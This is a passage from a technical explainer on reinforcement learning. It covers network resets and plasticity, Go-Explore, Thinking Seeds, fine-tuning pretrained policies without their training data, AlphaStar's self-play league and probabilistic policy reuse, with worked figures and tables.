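Bordne and Biedenkapp compared resets with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer. They trained SAC on three control tasks with added noise, using five runs per setting. With noisy sensors, resets alone had the best combined score, and their lead over plain SAC grew with the noise. Adding layer normalisation to the resets lowered the combined score at every level of sensor noise, but with noisy motors, using both did better than resets alone.

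Their measurements support both explanations. Plasticity fell most early in training, and most of the runs that never improved on the four-legged task had lost nearly all of it. In that task's noisiest setting, plain SAC's value estimates also diverged, and training did not recover. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that for SAC in noisy environments, stable value estimates matter more than avoiding overfitting to early data. On the easiest task, the more plastic agents scored slightly worse, so more plasticity does not always improve performance.

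Before a reset, an engineer can check whether the value estimates have diverged. If the reward never exceeds 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A value estimate of 10,000 is therefore a sign that the network needs normalisation, and a reset alone may only postpone the next failure.

### Smaller and gentler resets

Some methods reinitialise less of the network. *Plasticine* (2025) describes ReDo, which checks all neurons on a batch of training data at fixed intervals and resets only the dormant ones. Shrink-and-Perturb moves the network part of the way back to a fresh start by scaling every weight down and adding a little random noise. A partial reset is not always better. When Nikishin and colleagues reinitialised each weight with probability one half, DrQ performed about as well as, or worse than, it did when they reset its last layers.

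An even smaller intervention clears only the optimizer's running averages. Nikishin and colleagues found that this had almost no effect on DrQ, whose averages refresh within about a thousand updates anyway. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) reports moderate improvements on Rainbow, even when the averages were cleared at random moments. Since the two results come from different algorithms and benchmarks, and clearing the averages leaves the policy's weights intact, the method is worth a quick test.

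Large networks may not need resets if many of their connections are removed. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that these sparse networks kept their ability to learn, while dense networks relied on resets to recover it.

### Training the replacement before it acts

AltNet avoids the drop in performance by keeping two networks with a shared buffer. One network acts while both learn. At a fixed interval, the algorithm resets the acting network and hands control to the other one. The interval in environment steps is

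200,000 / (replay ratio × number of networks)

With two networks and one update per step, the networks swap roles every 100,000 steps, so a reset network trains for that long before it controls the agent.

Maheshwari and colleagues compared AltNet with three alternatives on four control tasks, with ten runs each. One alternative was an ensemble that resets one network at a time and lets all networks propose actions, including the newly reset one. The table gives the average return over all of training, which includes the drops after resets as well as the final performance.

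| Method | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 430 | 409 |
| Standard resets | 467 | 565 |
| Ensemble with resets | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

AltNet's performance did not drop after resets. Shrinking its two networks so that together they matched the size of SAC's single network barely changed the result, so the extra capacity does not explain the gain. Although the averages don't show it, standard resets at one update per step lowered the return on a running task from 616 to 530, which fits the harm that Nikishin and colleagues saw at the same ratio.

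AltNet also worked with PPO. On a four-legged task lasting ten million steps, plain PPO improved and then declined. PPO with standard resets collapsed after each reset because it had no buffer to relearn from. AltNet scored nearly twice as high as plain PPO because its idle network learned from the acting network's fresh data.

### Better learning or better exploration?

There is good evidence that resets restore learning. A fresh network succeeded when given a failing agent's buffer, so the old weights were the obstacle. Nikishin and colleagues also examined a DrQ agent that scored almost nothing on a pole-swinging task with rare rewards. It had reached the goal in about 2% of its recorded attempts but had not learned from them. With resets, DrQ learned a nearly optimal policy. They concluded that resets had fixed a problem with optimisation rather than exploration.

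The evidence that resets increase exploration is much weaker. AltNet did no better with four networks taking turns than with two, although more networks might help if varied behaviour were the main benefit. Maheshwari and colleagues concluded that variety among policies was not a main cause of the gains, though they still think it may help. Two networks might already provide all the useful variety. The comparisons also report returns, not how many different states the agents visited, so they cannot show whether resets increase exploration.

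Resetting a network's weights does not guarantee varied behaviour, because the new network may favour the same arbitrary action in nearly every state. Any effect is also brief. If recovery takes 5,000 steps and resets are 200,000 steps apart, the agent acts like an untrained one for only 2.5% of the time. If a walking robot's replay buffer contains only a shuffling gait, the network will probably relearn that gait. More often, a reset probably improves exploration indirectly, because a robot that learns to stride can reach places its old gait never took it.

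Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, asks which of the two limits progress. A practitioner can get a first answer for a particular robot by comparing its best recorded attempts with its present performance. If the buffer holds long strides that the policy never reproduces, a reset could help. If even the best attempts are shuffles, the robot needs different data, and exploration methods are a more direct way to get it than a reset. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides these methods into those guided by uncertainty and those that add an internal reward, such as one for reaching something new.

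Another option is to restart the episode while keeping the network's weights. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), the agent returns to its starting state at random moments. On MountainCar, DQN learned faster with these resets when exploration was hard and rewards were sparse. Resetting ends long, unproductive trajectories, but it also takes the agent away from any promising state it has just reached.

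### Go-Explore's archive of places worth returning to

An exploring agent can forget how to reach its best discoveries. Suppose the robot finds the foot of an unexplored staircase, then spends a week in another wing of the building. By the time it has finished exploring that wing, training may have overwritten the route to the stairs. In 2019, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues called this detachment. They also described derailment, in which the policy still contains the route but the agent's own random actions take it off course. If the route takes 100 precise steps and 5% of the agent's actions are random, the chance of completing it without a random action is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

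Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places outside the network's weights. For Atari games, it shrinks each screen to a tiny greyscale picture and treats all states with the same picture as one cell. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells it has seldom visited.
2. Return there without exploring, for example by loading a saved state of the game.
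3. Explore from that point with random actions.
4. Add every new cell to the archive, along with the way to reach it. If a known cell now has a higher score or a shorter route, replace the old entry.

The exploration phase needs no neural network, so it has no weights to overwrite. A second phase then trains a policy to imitate the best routes and cope with small disturbances.

Rainbow had needed older data to find the rare rewards in Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on that game, almost four times the previous best. The average rose above 650,000 when its cells were based on game knowledge, such as the character's position. The version with game knowledge also averaged almost 60,000 points on Pitfall, another game with very rare rewards. No earlier algorithm had scored above zero on Pitfall without human demonstrations.

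Earlier methods did not reload saved game states during training, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of reloading, which a physical robot cannot do. The team's 2021 version, in *First Return, Then Explore*, can instead train a policy to travel to a chosen cell. This removes the need for saved states, but returning to a cell then depends on a network again.

### Thinking Seeds: restarting from a model's own partial answers

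A language model can return to an earlier state easily, because its state is just the prompt and the text written so far. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Seeds*, use this to counter a narrowing of the model's answers during reinforcement learning. As training makes the model more certain, it stops producing some partial solutions that it used to reach. (This Yang is not the author of the replay studies described earlier.)

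They first let an earlier version of a model write half of each answer and the final version finish it. With eight or more attempts per problem, the two versions together solved more of the hard problems than the final model alone. With fewer attempts, neither approach was consistently better.

Their training method works in cycles of T steps. At the start of a cycle, the model writes answers for the next T batches of problems. It trains on the first batch as usual. For each later batch, the algorithm cuts the stored answers short, and the current model writes new endings for these shortened answers, called seeds. With T = 8, seven of every eight batches start from seeds, and no seed is more than seven training steps old.

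Better starting points might help because the algorithm scores answers by comparing eight attempts at the same problem, and the model learns nothing when all eight are wrong. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, all eight are wrong 66% of the time. If better starting points raised that chance to 15%, all eight would be wrong 27% of the time.

| Model and test | Ordinary training | Thinking Seeds |
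|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics tests | 48.30 | 51.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, same tests | 53.77 | 54.45 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, code generation | 48.58 | 50.20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, learning only from the new endings | 48.58 | 52.19 |

The table's results come from cutting at a fixed fraction of the length. Cutting instead where the model was most uncertain about the next word gave 49.25 and 49.46 on the mathematics tests, and the second score is worse than that of ordinary training. Yang, Bi and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the gain of 0.68 points on the second model may be chance. For mathematics, they also report results from the best settings they tried, which favours their method. Training steps took 10–20% longer.

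Like Go-Explore, Thinking Seeds returns to a state before trying something new, but it has no lasting archive. It replaces its seeds every cycle and does not select them for being rare or promising. The seeds are also very recent, whereas the relay experiment used a checkpoint chosen for its strength, so that experiment is only indirect evidence for why the training method works.

### Choosing the scope and timing of a reset

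An engineer can test a reset before replacing the old policy by training a newly initialized network on a copy of the buffer. The new network then trains briefly in a simulator or a padded test area to correct any overestimated values. If it soon walks better than the old policy, the old weights were limiting the robot. If it learns the same shuffling gait, the engineer can next change how the robot explores.

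How much of the network to reset depends mainly on how hard the features are to relearn. Nikishin and colleagues could reset all of SAC's layers when its inputs were numerical measurements, but resetting all of SPR noticeably lowered its Atari scores. They suggest starting with the last one to three layers. For DrQ, resetting the value network had the largest effect, and resetting the policy and value networks together was most reliable. The reset should include the target network, a slowly updated copy of the value network that supplies the values of next states. Otherwise, inflated values can return through the training targets.

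Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten resets per run. The first reset usually helps most, and on some tasks it is enough. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest resetting often at first and less often later, because the loss of plasticity after each reset became smaller, but they did not test such a schedule. Performance can decline if resets stop altogether, as it did on the four-legged task when Maheshwari and colleagues ended AltNet's resets after 400,000 of a million steps. The last reset still has to leave the policy enough time to recover. A saved checkpoint lets the engineer return to the old policy if the new one turns out worse.

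A temporary collapse in performance only wastes computing time in a simulator, but it can injure people if the policy controls a robot that carries parcels among them. A newly reset network should therefore not control such a robot. The engineer can train the replacement separately, as AltNet does, and switch only after it passes the same safety tests as the old policy. If there is nowhere safe to train and test the replacement, the working policy should stay in place.

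A reset is also a bad idea when the buffer no longer covers what the policy can do. In Maheshwari and colleagues' experiments, cutting the buffer from a million transitions to 400,000 noticeably lowered AltNet's performance. If the stair recordings are gone, a reset would erase the robot's ability to climb stairs unless it practises on stairs again or the engineer has a saved copy. The same applies to a pretrained policy whose training data is no longer available, because the weights may be the only record of the actions it learned to prefer.

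## Continuing from a pretrained policy without its training data

Suppose a delivery company buys a robot that can already walk. The manufacturer hands over the trained networks but not the recordings used to train them, which show the inside of other customers' buildings. The company wants the robot to improve on its own ramps and stairs, so it needs no-retention fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a pretrained agent without its pretraining dataset. Privacy rules, licences and storage limits can all make this necessary. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, December 2024) adds that training on a large old dataset is slow and expensive, so an engineer may prefer to drop it even when nothing requires it.

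### Data, networks or both

An engineer who has everything can choose what to carry into the new phase.

| What the engineer keeps | Robot's first behaviour | Training batches |
|---|---|---|
| Data and networks | Pretrained | Old and new transitions |
| Data only | Untrained | Old and new transitions |
| Networks only | Pretrained | New transitions |

Methods usually keep both the pretrained networks and their training data, and some add to them. For example, *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps both and trains a second value network before fine-tuning starts.

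Keeping only the data works surprisingly well. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which starts SAC from random weights and draws half of each batch from the old data and half from the new. It also trains an ensemble of value networks, usually ten, with layer normalisation to limit overestimates for actions missing from the data. On three tasks with a simulated hand and only 22 human demonstrations, agents without the normalisation made no progress.

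Ball and colleagues compared RLPD with the best earlier methods on 21 tasks, with ten runs each. RLPD matched or beat those methods even though they had pretrained their networks, and it needed only around 10,000 new steps to catch up.

Half-and-half sampling keeps old data from crowding out new experience. If the engineer loads a million old transitions into an ordinary buffer and the robot then takes 10,000 steps, a uniform batch of 256 contains on average about 2.5 new transitions, whereas RLPD's contains 128. When Ball and colleagues filled the buffer with plentiful but mediocre walking data, agents got a head start but then struggled to improve, a problem that half-and-half sampling avoided.

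The delivery company can't use RLPD because it doesn't have the training data. Even if it did, RLPD would train a new policy from scratch, so the robot would fall over at first.

### A temporary drop or a lasting loss

Zhou and colleagues first tried the obvious approach, which is to keep the networks, delete the data and carry on with the same algorithm. They did this on a simulated kitchen task, where a robot arm has to complete four jobs in sequence, with three algorithms:

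- CQL deliberately gives low values to actions that the dataset lacks, so that the policy does not chase overestimates.
- CalQL is a version of CQL that keeps its estimates on a more realistic scale for later fine-tuning.
- IQL trains its policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated value.

With CQL and IQL, success fell almost to zero at the start of fine-tuning and never recovered. With CalQL, it fell and then recovered, but hardly rose above its pretrained level.

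Zhou and colleagues call the initial drop "unlearning", whether or not the agent later recovers. They reserve "forgetting" for damage so severe that recovery becomes nearly impossible, a case of the catastrophic forgetting described earlier. For example, a robot has unlearned if it stumbles for an hour and then walks better than before, but it has probably forgotten if it still can't walk a week later.

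Some unlearning may be unavoidable. If a peg fits its hole only at one exact angle, a tiny change in the policy can turn success into failure, even though the network has lost very little of what it learned.

Early in fine-tuning, losing useful knowledge looks the same as dropping knowledge that the new task does not need. To distinguish them, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its pretrained version, both on states from the old dataset and on states that the agent now visited. With the method they proposed, the policy changed on the old states but stayed close to the original on the current ones. They interpreted this as dropping knowledge that the new task did not need. That is fine for an ant-shaped robot that will only ever run to one corner of a maze, but a delivery robot that practises on ramps all month may still need to climb stairs.

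### One pessimistic update

The collapse begins in the value estimates. Suppose the robot takes a step that earns no reward and arrives in a state where its next action is really worth 10. The old data never showed that action in that state, so the pessimistic value network puts it at 2. With γ = 0.99, the target for the step is

0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98

when it should be 9.9. The error then travels backwards. If the step before also earned nothing, its target becomes 0.99 × 1.98, or about 1.96, instead of about 9.8.

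Zhou and colleagues call this the downward spiral. A good step now looks bad, so the policy moves away from it, often towards actions that the data cover no better. Continuing with CQL or CalQL makes this worse, because their penalty keeps lowering the value of anything missing from the small new buffer. New experience eventually corrects the estimates, but by then the policy has already adapted to the wrong ones.

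Old data slow the spiral because they continue to supply targets from familiar states. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CalQL on the kitchen task with 0, 5, 10 or 25% old data in each batch. With smaller shares, estimates on the old dataset diverged further, TD errors there grew larger, and performance suffered. Errors on the newly collected data stayed small in all four cases, so an engineer who watched only the training loss would not notice the problem.

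### WSRL: 5,000 steps before the first update

The remedy, WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning), loads the pretrained policy and value network and starts with an empty buffer. For the first 5,000 steps, it collects data with the frozen policy and trains nothing. It then trains with SAC without any pessimism, using four updates per step, ten value networks and layer normalisation.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the warm-up works because the frozen policy still behaves much as it did in the old data, so it produces transitions whose values are less pessimistic. Training on these transitions brings the value estimates back to a realistic scale, a process they call recalibration.

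Several tests support this account:

- When random actions filled the buffer instead, the agents did little better than with no warm-up. This counts against the idea that the warm-up merely stops the network overfitting to its first few transitions.
- Five thousand transitions taken from the old dataset worked about as well on the hand tasks, slightly worse in the kitchen and much worse in the mazes. The maze data cover the whole maze, so a random sample contains little about the route that matters.
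- A warm-up of 1,000 steps sometimes left training unstable or lowered final performance. With 20,000 steps, agents on one kitchen task improved more slowly.

When no method kept the old data, WSRL clearly beat most of the alternatives on seven tasks. The closest was JSRL, in which the pretrained policy controls the first part of an episode and the policy in training controls the rest. JSRL matched WSRL on the hand tasks but did much worse in the mazes and the kitchen. WSRL also learned at least as fast as methods that did keep the old data, including RLPD and CalQL, when these used the same number of updates and value networks.

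Zhou and colleagues also had a real robot arm insert a peg. The pretrained policy succeeded from 13 of 20 starting positions. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of training, it succeeded from all 20. A system built on RLPD, with the same prior data in its buffer, succeeded from none after 50 minutes. However, that system normally needs more than an hour on this task without human help, so the comparison stopped before the system could be expected to succeed.

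### Whether old data slow later progress

Zhou and colleagues conclude that old data help at the start of fine-tuning and hurt later. Their main evidence is that CalQL with retained data improved more slowly than RLPD in three environments, even though CalQL started from pretrained networks. But RLPD trains on the old data too, so the data alone can't explain the difference. CalQL's pessimism is a more likely cause, because after an identical warm-up, agents that continued with CalQL learned much more slowly than agents that switched to SAC.

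A cleaner comparison is WSRL with and without the whole old dataset in its buffer. On average, including the dataset did not help, and it slightly slowed learning later in the run. That fits what Ball and colleagues saw when old transitions far outnumbered new ones. An engineer could probably avoid most of the slowdown by fixing the share of old data in each batch.

### When the dataset is worth more than the policy

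WSRL depends on successful pretraining. On a task where a simulated hand must pick up a ball and move it, the policy pretrained with CalQL scored almost zero, and WSRL never learned the task, while RLPD did far better.

In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) turned this into a rule: protect the pretrained policy or the dataset, whichever has the higher average return. (This is a different Li from the author of the quadruped study.) If the policy earns 80 and the recorded walks average 50, the engineer should protect the policy. If skilled operators produced recordings that average 90 and the policy trained on them earns 5, the engineer should protect the recordings.

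The test of the rule covered 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining algorithm, with ten runs each. For each combination, it compared the better of two methods that rely on the pretrained networks with the better of two that replay old data.

| Before fine-tuning | Networks better | No clear difference | Old data better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy beats dataset (32 cases) | 24 | 6 | 2 |
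| About equal (8) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dataset beats policy (23) | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule predicted the result correctly in 45 cases and predicted the opposite of the result in 3. In the 23 cases where the dataset was better, resetting the networks and keeping only the data beat keeping both 13 times, so starting from a poor pretrained network can be worse than starting from a newly initialized one.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that average return ignores how much of the environment the data cover. Broad but clumsy recordings would surely sometimes be worth keeping. Still, an engineer can calculate average return in an afternoon, and it predicted results better than the more elaborate measures Li's team tried. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the fine-tuning algorithm as something to choose for each problem, since no single algorithm is best for all of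 them.

### Whether to keep the value network

The manufacturer may supply the policy without its value network. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) found that this may make little difference. On six robot-arm tasks, the researchers started from the same pretrained policy with either a pretrained or a random value network. Pretraining the value network brought little or no improvement, and on several tasks it slowed learning.

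Their explanation is that the pretrained network estimates how well the old policy will do, while fine-tuning needs estimates for the better policy it is moving towards. Training the network offline to favour higher-value actions did not close the gap.

This does not quite contradict WSRL. Zhou and colleagues found that a pretrained value network sped up learning in the mazes, which the dataset covered broadly, but added little on the hand and kitchen tasks. Dong and colleagues pretrained on successful demonstrations, and a value network trained on only one way of doing a task can't estimate much about the others. Their agents also drew half of each batch from the old data, so the experiment doesn't show how well a randomly initialized value network would work without that data.

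Another method trains several policies on the same demonstrations, runs each one, and starts the replay buffer with their pooled attempts. This improved fine-tuning by 26% on average over pretraining the value network. With the total number of attempts fixed, five extra policies worked best. An engineer who knows a dataset will soon be deleted could train such a group beforehand, although nobody has yet tested the method after deleting the data.

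### Imitating yourself

In October 2026, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found a second failure, this one in the policy itself (*Freeze, Don't Clone*). Many pretrained policies learn partly by imitating the dataset's actions, which is called behavioural cloning. If the algorithm keeps its imitation term after the dataset is gone, the policy can only imitate the agent's own recent actions.

A flow policy turns random noise into an action through a series of learned adjustments, and it can represent several different ways of acting in one state. An ordinary Gaussian policy describes the possible actions with a single bell curve. If half the recordings show the robot passing a post on the left and half on the right, the curve centres on going straight ahead, into the post. A flow policy can produce both left and right turns without the mixture in between. Islam and colleagues call a pretrained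 network of this kind a behavioural prior.

They tested three algorithms that separate proposing actions from choosing among them:

- IFQL samples 32 or 64 actions from the flow policy and executes the one with the highest estimated value.
- QC does the same with sequences of five actions.
- FQL trains a second, faster network to find high-value actions while staying close to what the flow policy would do.

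Suppose the robot's flow policy proposes three ways through a narrow door, one of them a sidestep, each a third of the time. The chance that none of 32 proposals is a sidestep is about two in a million. Now suppose the value network wrongly ranks the sidestep last for a while. The robot stops using it, the buffer fills with the other two ways, and continued imitation cuts the sidestep's share of proposals to 1%. The chance that none of 32 proposals is a sidestep is then 72%, so even after the value network has learned that sidestepping is best, the robot usually can't choose it.

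The remedy is to freeze the flow policy when the data are no longer available and keep training the value network and FQL's second network. The robot's behavior can still change because the choice among the proposals changes.

### Results of freezing the policy

Islam and colleagues pretrained each algorithm for a million updates, deleted the data and continued training for a million steps. They tested 35 tasks, five in each of seven domains, with three runs per task. The tasks included a robot arm stacking cubes, an ant-shaped robot playing football and a humanoid in a maze. Freezing improved the overall results of all three algorithms, often bringing them close to those of agents that had kept the data. IFQL improved the most.

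They also tried stopping the imitation later. The table gives the final success rates on the cube and football tasks.

| Imitation stops after | Cubes (cube-double) | Football (antsoccer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Stopping imitation at once worked best, but stopping late still recovered part of the lost performance. The rise from 0.53 to 0.61 on the cubes is odd and may be noise, since there were few runs. The amount of performance lost also varies between experiments. In another of the paper's tests, FQL agents that never stopped imitating ended at zero on both tasks.

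Making the imitation term ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse, and neither did clearing the optimizer's running averages. With a long warm-up, in which the pretrained policy first collected 25,000 transitions, agents that kept imitating no longer fell to zero. They still finished well below agents that had the same warm-up and a frozen policy.

In measurements on held-out old data, the layer nearest the output changed first, within 1,000 to 10,000 steps. Within 100,000 steps, the policy reproduced the recorded actions much less accurately. The actions it proposed in any one state also became more alike. The value network then grew worse at telling the best fifth of recorded attempts from the worst. The imitation term never trains that network, so the damage must have reached it through the narrower data.

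The same approach worked with human demonstrations of two arm tasks. After pretraining on deliberately poor data, agents with a frozen policy still improved on their starting level. Freezing the policy isn't enough by itself, though. Cutting the link between FQL's second network and the frozen one reduced success from 0.98 to zero on the cubes and from 0.30 to zero at football.

### The Gaussian result

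When Islam and colleagues replaced IFQL's flow policy with a Gaussian one, the agents stopped improving. The performance of ReBRAC, which has a Gaussian policy and no separate prior, collapsed with or without imitation. Islam and colleagues conclude that a frozen prior has to be expressive, meaning able to represent several distinct options.

This makes sense for IFQL, because a frozen Gaussian policy proposes 32 similar actions, and choosing the best of them gains little. But Gaussian policies can improve without their pretraining data, as WSRL's SAC policy did on most of its tasks. In WSRL, the value estimates change the policy directly, so it can move to actions it rarely proposed before. ReBRAC's collapse is harder to explain. The lack of a warm-up may have contributed. Li and colleagues, working on other tasks, fine-tuned policies pretrained with ReBRAC, and a 5,000-step warm-up usually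 worked well when the policy was better than its dataset.

### How the two explanations fit together

Zhou and colleagues blame value estimates that start too low, while Islam and colleagues blame a policy that narrows. Both problems can occur in the same agent and make each other worse. Wrong value estimates make the robot drop useful actions, imitation then removes those actions from its policy, and the resulting narrow data make the estimates worse. The 25,000-transition test is the best evidence that there are two separate problems, since the warm-up removed part of the damage and freezing removed more.

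The second explanation may also account for Zhou and colleagues' finding that IQL collapsed as badly as CQL, even though they describe IQL as not pessimistic at all. IQL trains its policy by weighted imitation, so once the data was gone it was imitating its own actions. This is a guess, because nobody has rerun the kitchen task with IQL's policy frozen.

A result from Zhou and colleagues seems to point the other way. They froze WSRL's policy for the first 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the value network learned, and performance still dropped once the policy began to train. But they froze the whole policy for a short time, whereas Islam and colleagues freeze only the source of proposals and keep it frozen throughout. After a temporary freeze, the policy still has to adjust to its new values.

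Findings on continued imitation conflict. In Li and colleagues' experiments, agents that kept their pretraining constraints (pessimism or imitation, depending on the algorithm) on new data alone had smaller early drops in performance, but they usually improved less than agents with a plain warm-up. In Islam and colleagues' experiments, imitating new data was ruinous. The tasks and policy types differ, and nobody has compared WSRL with a frozen flow policy on the same benchmark. For now, the safest reading is that continued imitation at best limits improvement.

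### A procedure for the delivery robot

No experiment has tested these steps as a whole. They combine the parts with the best support.

1. Before anyone deletes the data, compare the policy's average return with the dataset's. If the policy is much worse, try hard to keep the data and use RLPD.
2. While the data are still there, save the policy, the value network and the optimizer's state. If the rules allow it, also set aside a few thousand old transitions for testing only. Consider training several extra policies with different random seeds.
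3. Find out whether the algorithm contains an imitation term or a pessimism penalty. With a flow or diffusion policy, freeze the network that proposes actions and let the value network choose among them. With a Gaussian policy, switch to a standard algorithm such as SAC.
4. Run the pretrained policy unchanged for about 5,000 steps, on the ramps and stairs where it will work. Make sure that these include whole attempts from start to finish.
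5. Train with layer normalisation and several value networks, and expect performance to dip. As with a reset, a robot that works among people should go through this somewhere safe.
6. Decide in advance how long the dip may last, and go back to the saved networks if the robot has not begun to recover by then.

The warm-up recordings are useful for monitoring as well as training. The engineer knows the return that followed each recorded action and can run the policy on the same states again every few thousand steps.

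| Warning sign | Probable cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimates on the warm-up data fall far below the returns that followed | Downward spiral | Reload the networks, remove the pessimism penalty and lengthen the warm-up |
| The policy proposes ever more similar actions in the same states while returns fall | Imitation of its own recent behaviour | Stop the imitation and reload the saved policy |
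| Proposals stay varied, but good and bad warm-up attempts get similar values | The value network can't rank the options | Collect attempts from several different policies |
| Values rank attempts correctly, but returns stay flat | No proposal is good enough | Let the policy adapt, or train a new one |

Some readings that look alarming are harmless. If a Gaussian policy's variance shrinks while its returns rise, the policy is probably just learning. Errors on the held-out old data can also grow without harm. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, where the pretrained policy was better than its dataset, these errors rose steeply, but the value estimates there did not diverge. If the robot will need its old skills again, the engineer has to test those skills directly.

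A frozen policy is also limited to the kinds of action in its training data. Islam and colleagues expect that a large change in the environment would force it to adapt. If the company fits longer legs to the robot, the frozen network will still propose strides suited to the old ones.

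## Keeping earlier policies for later use

The manufacturer's policy can still be useful after the delivery robot has learned to walk better than it did on arrival. Besides proposing actions, as the frozen flow policies did during fine-tuning, a saved policy can serve as a practice opponent, give the agent a head start on a new task, or act as a reference that keeps later training from drifting too far. Which policies are worth keeping depends on how they will be used.

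### Why the latest opponent is not enough

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against copies of itself, usually the newest one. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the risk. If an agent mostly plays rock, its successor learns to play paper. The next version learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. The fourth version is therefore no better than the first, even though each one beats the version before it.

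Fictitious self-play breaks this cycle by training against an equal mixture of all past versions. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the pool starts with a single rock player. The best response is paper. Against a pool of one rock and one paper, paper averages 0.5 and scissors averages 0, so the next version plays paper again. Scissors becomes the best response only once the pool holds one rock and three papers, when it averages 0.5 and paper 0.25.

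As the pool grows, each new player changes it less, and the shares of rock, paper and scissors approach a third each. That mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can beat on average. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the mixture converges to an equilibrium in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The newest version may still always play scissors, so an engineer who keeps only that version loses the mixture's protection.

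### How AlphaStar chose its opponents

An equal mixture wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar therefore chose opponents by win rate. If the agent beats opponent B in a fraction x_B of games, the probability of playing B is

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The default weighting was f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, with a larger p putting more weight on the hardest opponents. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of similar strength. For three opponents and p = 2, the shares of games would be:

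| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal mixture | Weight (1 − x)² | Weight x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The default weighting never selects an opponent that the agent always beats. The agent may later forget how to beat that opponent, so this is safe only if the win rates are up to date. AlphaStar's training system kept re-estimating the win rates.

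Vinyals and colleagues trained a league of 12 agents. The three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, tried to beat all opponents. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all past players, chosen by win rate. The last 15% were against past exploiters and past main agents they could no longer beat. Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

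All 12 agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which had almost 900 players after 44 days. After adding a copy, main exploiters returned to a saved policy that imitated human players, and league exploiters did so a quarter of the time. They could therefore start looking for a new weakness with a competent policy, whereas the network resets described earlier start from random weights.

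A smaller experiment, on one map with one race, compared ways of choosing opponents. Elo measures playing strength. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any past version of itself, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions weighted by win rate | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
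| Half latest, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Training only against the latest version produced a strong agent that lost more often than it won against at least one past version of itself. Training only against past versions prevented most of this forgetting but produced a much weaker agent. Training against a mix of the two did well on both strength and forgetting. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it further to 1,824. Under the paper's rating formula, the total gain of 284 points means winning about 67% of games against an agent with the original rating.

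*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that using three types of agent in a full league greatly increases the computation. This may not be worthwhile for a small project. *Syllabus* (2024) reports no difference between self-play, fictitious self-play and win-rate weighting in a simple game of laser tag. However, the agents trained for 4,000 updates and saved a copy only every 800, so the pool stayed tiny. The test opponent also moved at random, so the test couldn't show whether an agent had forgotten how to beat a skilled player.

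Some methods do not keep a pool of earlier policies. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) contrasts leagues with DeepNash, an agent for the board game Stratego that seeks an equilibrium by regularising its policy.

### Starting a new task from an old policy

*Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006) used old policies to guide learning in a simulated office with 15 rooms. The building and the robot's movements stayed the same, but each task had a different goal. The robot earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. The average discounted reward per episode is called the gain, so a robot that always needed 20 steps would have a gain of about 0.36.

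At the start of each episode, the old policy chooses every action. Its share then falls by 5% per step, so at the fifteenth step it chooses the action slightly less than half the time. The new policy and random exploration supply the rest, and the new policy's share grows as the episode goes on. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can train the new policy on all these steps.

When the old policy's goal was in the same room as the new goal, the gain passed 0.15 within 100 episodes. With policies for very different tasks, it stayed below 0.05 over 2,000 episodes, which was worse than learning from scratch, an effect called harmful transfer. For example, a policy that always sends the robot to the east wing will keep doing so even if the new goal is in the west wing.

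The engineer may not know in advance which policy will help, so the agent tries them all. Before each episode, it chooses policy j with probability

e^(τW_j) / Σ e^(τW_p)

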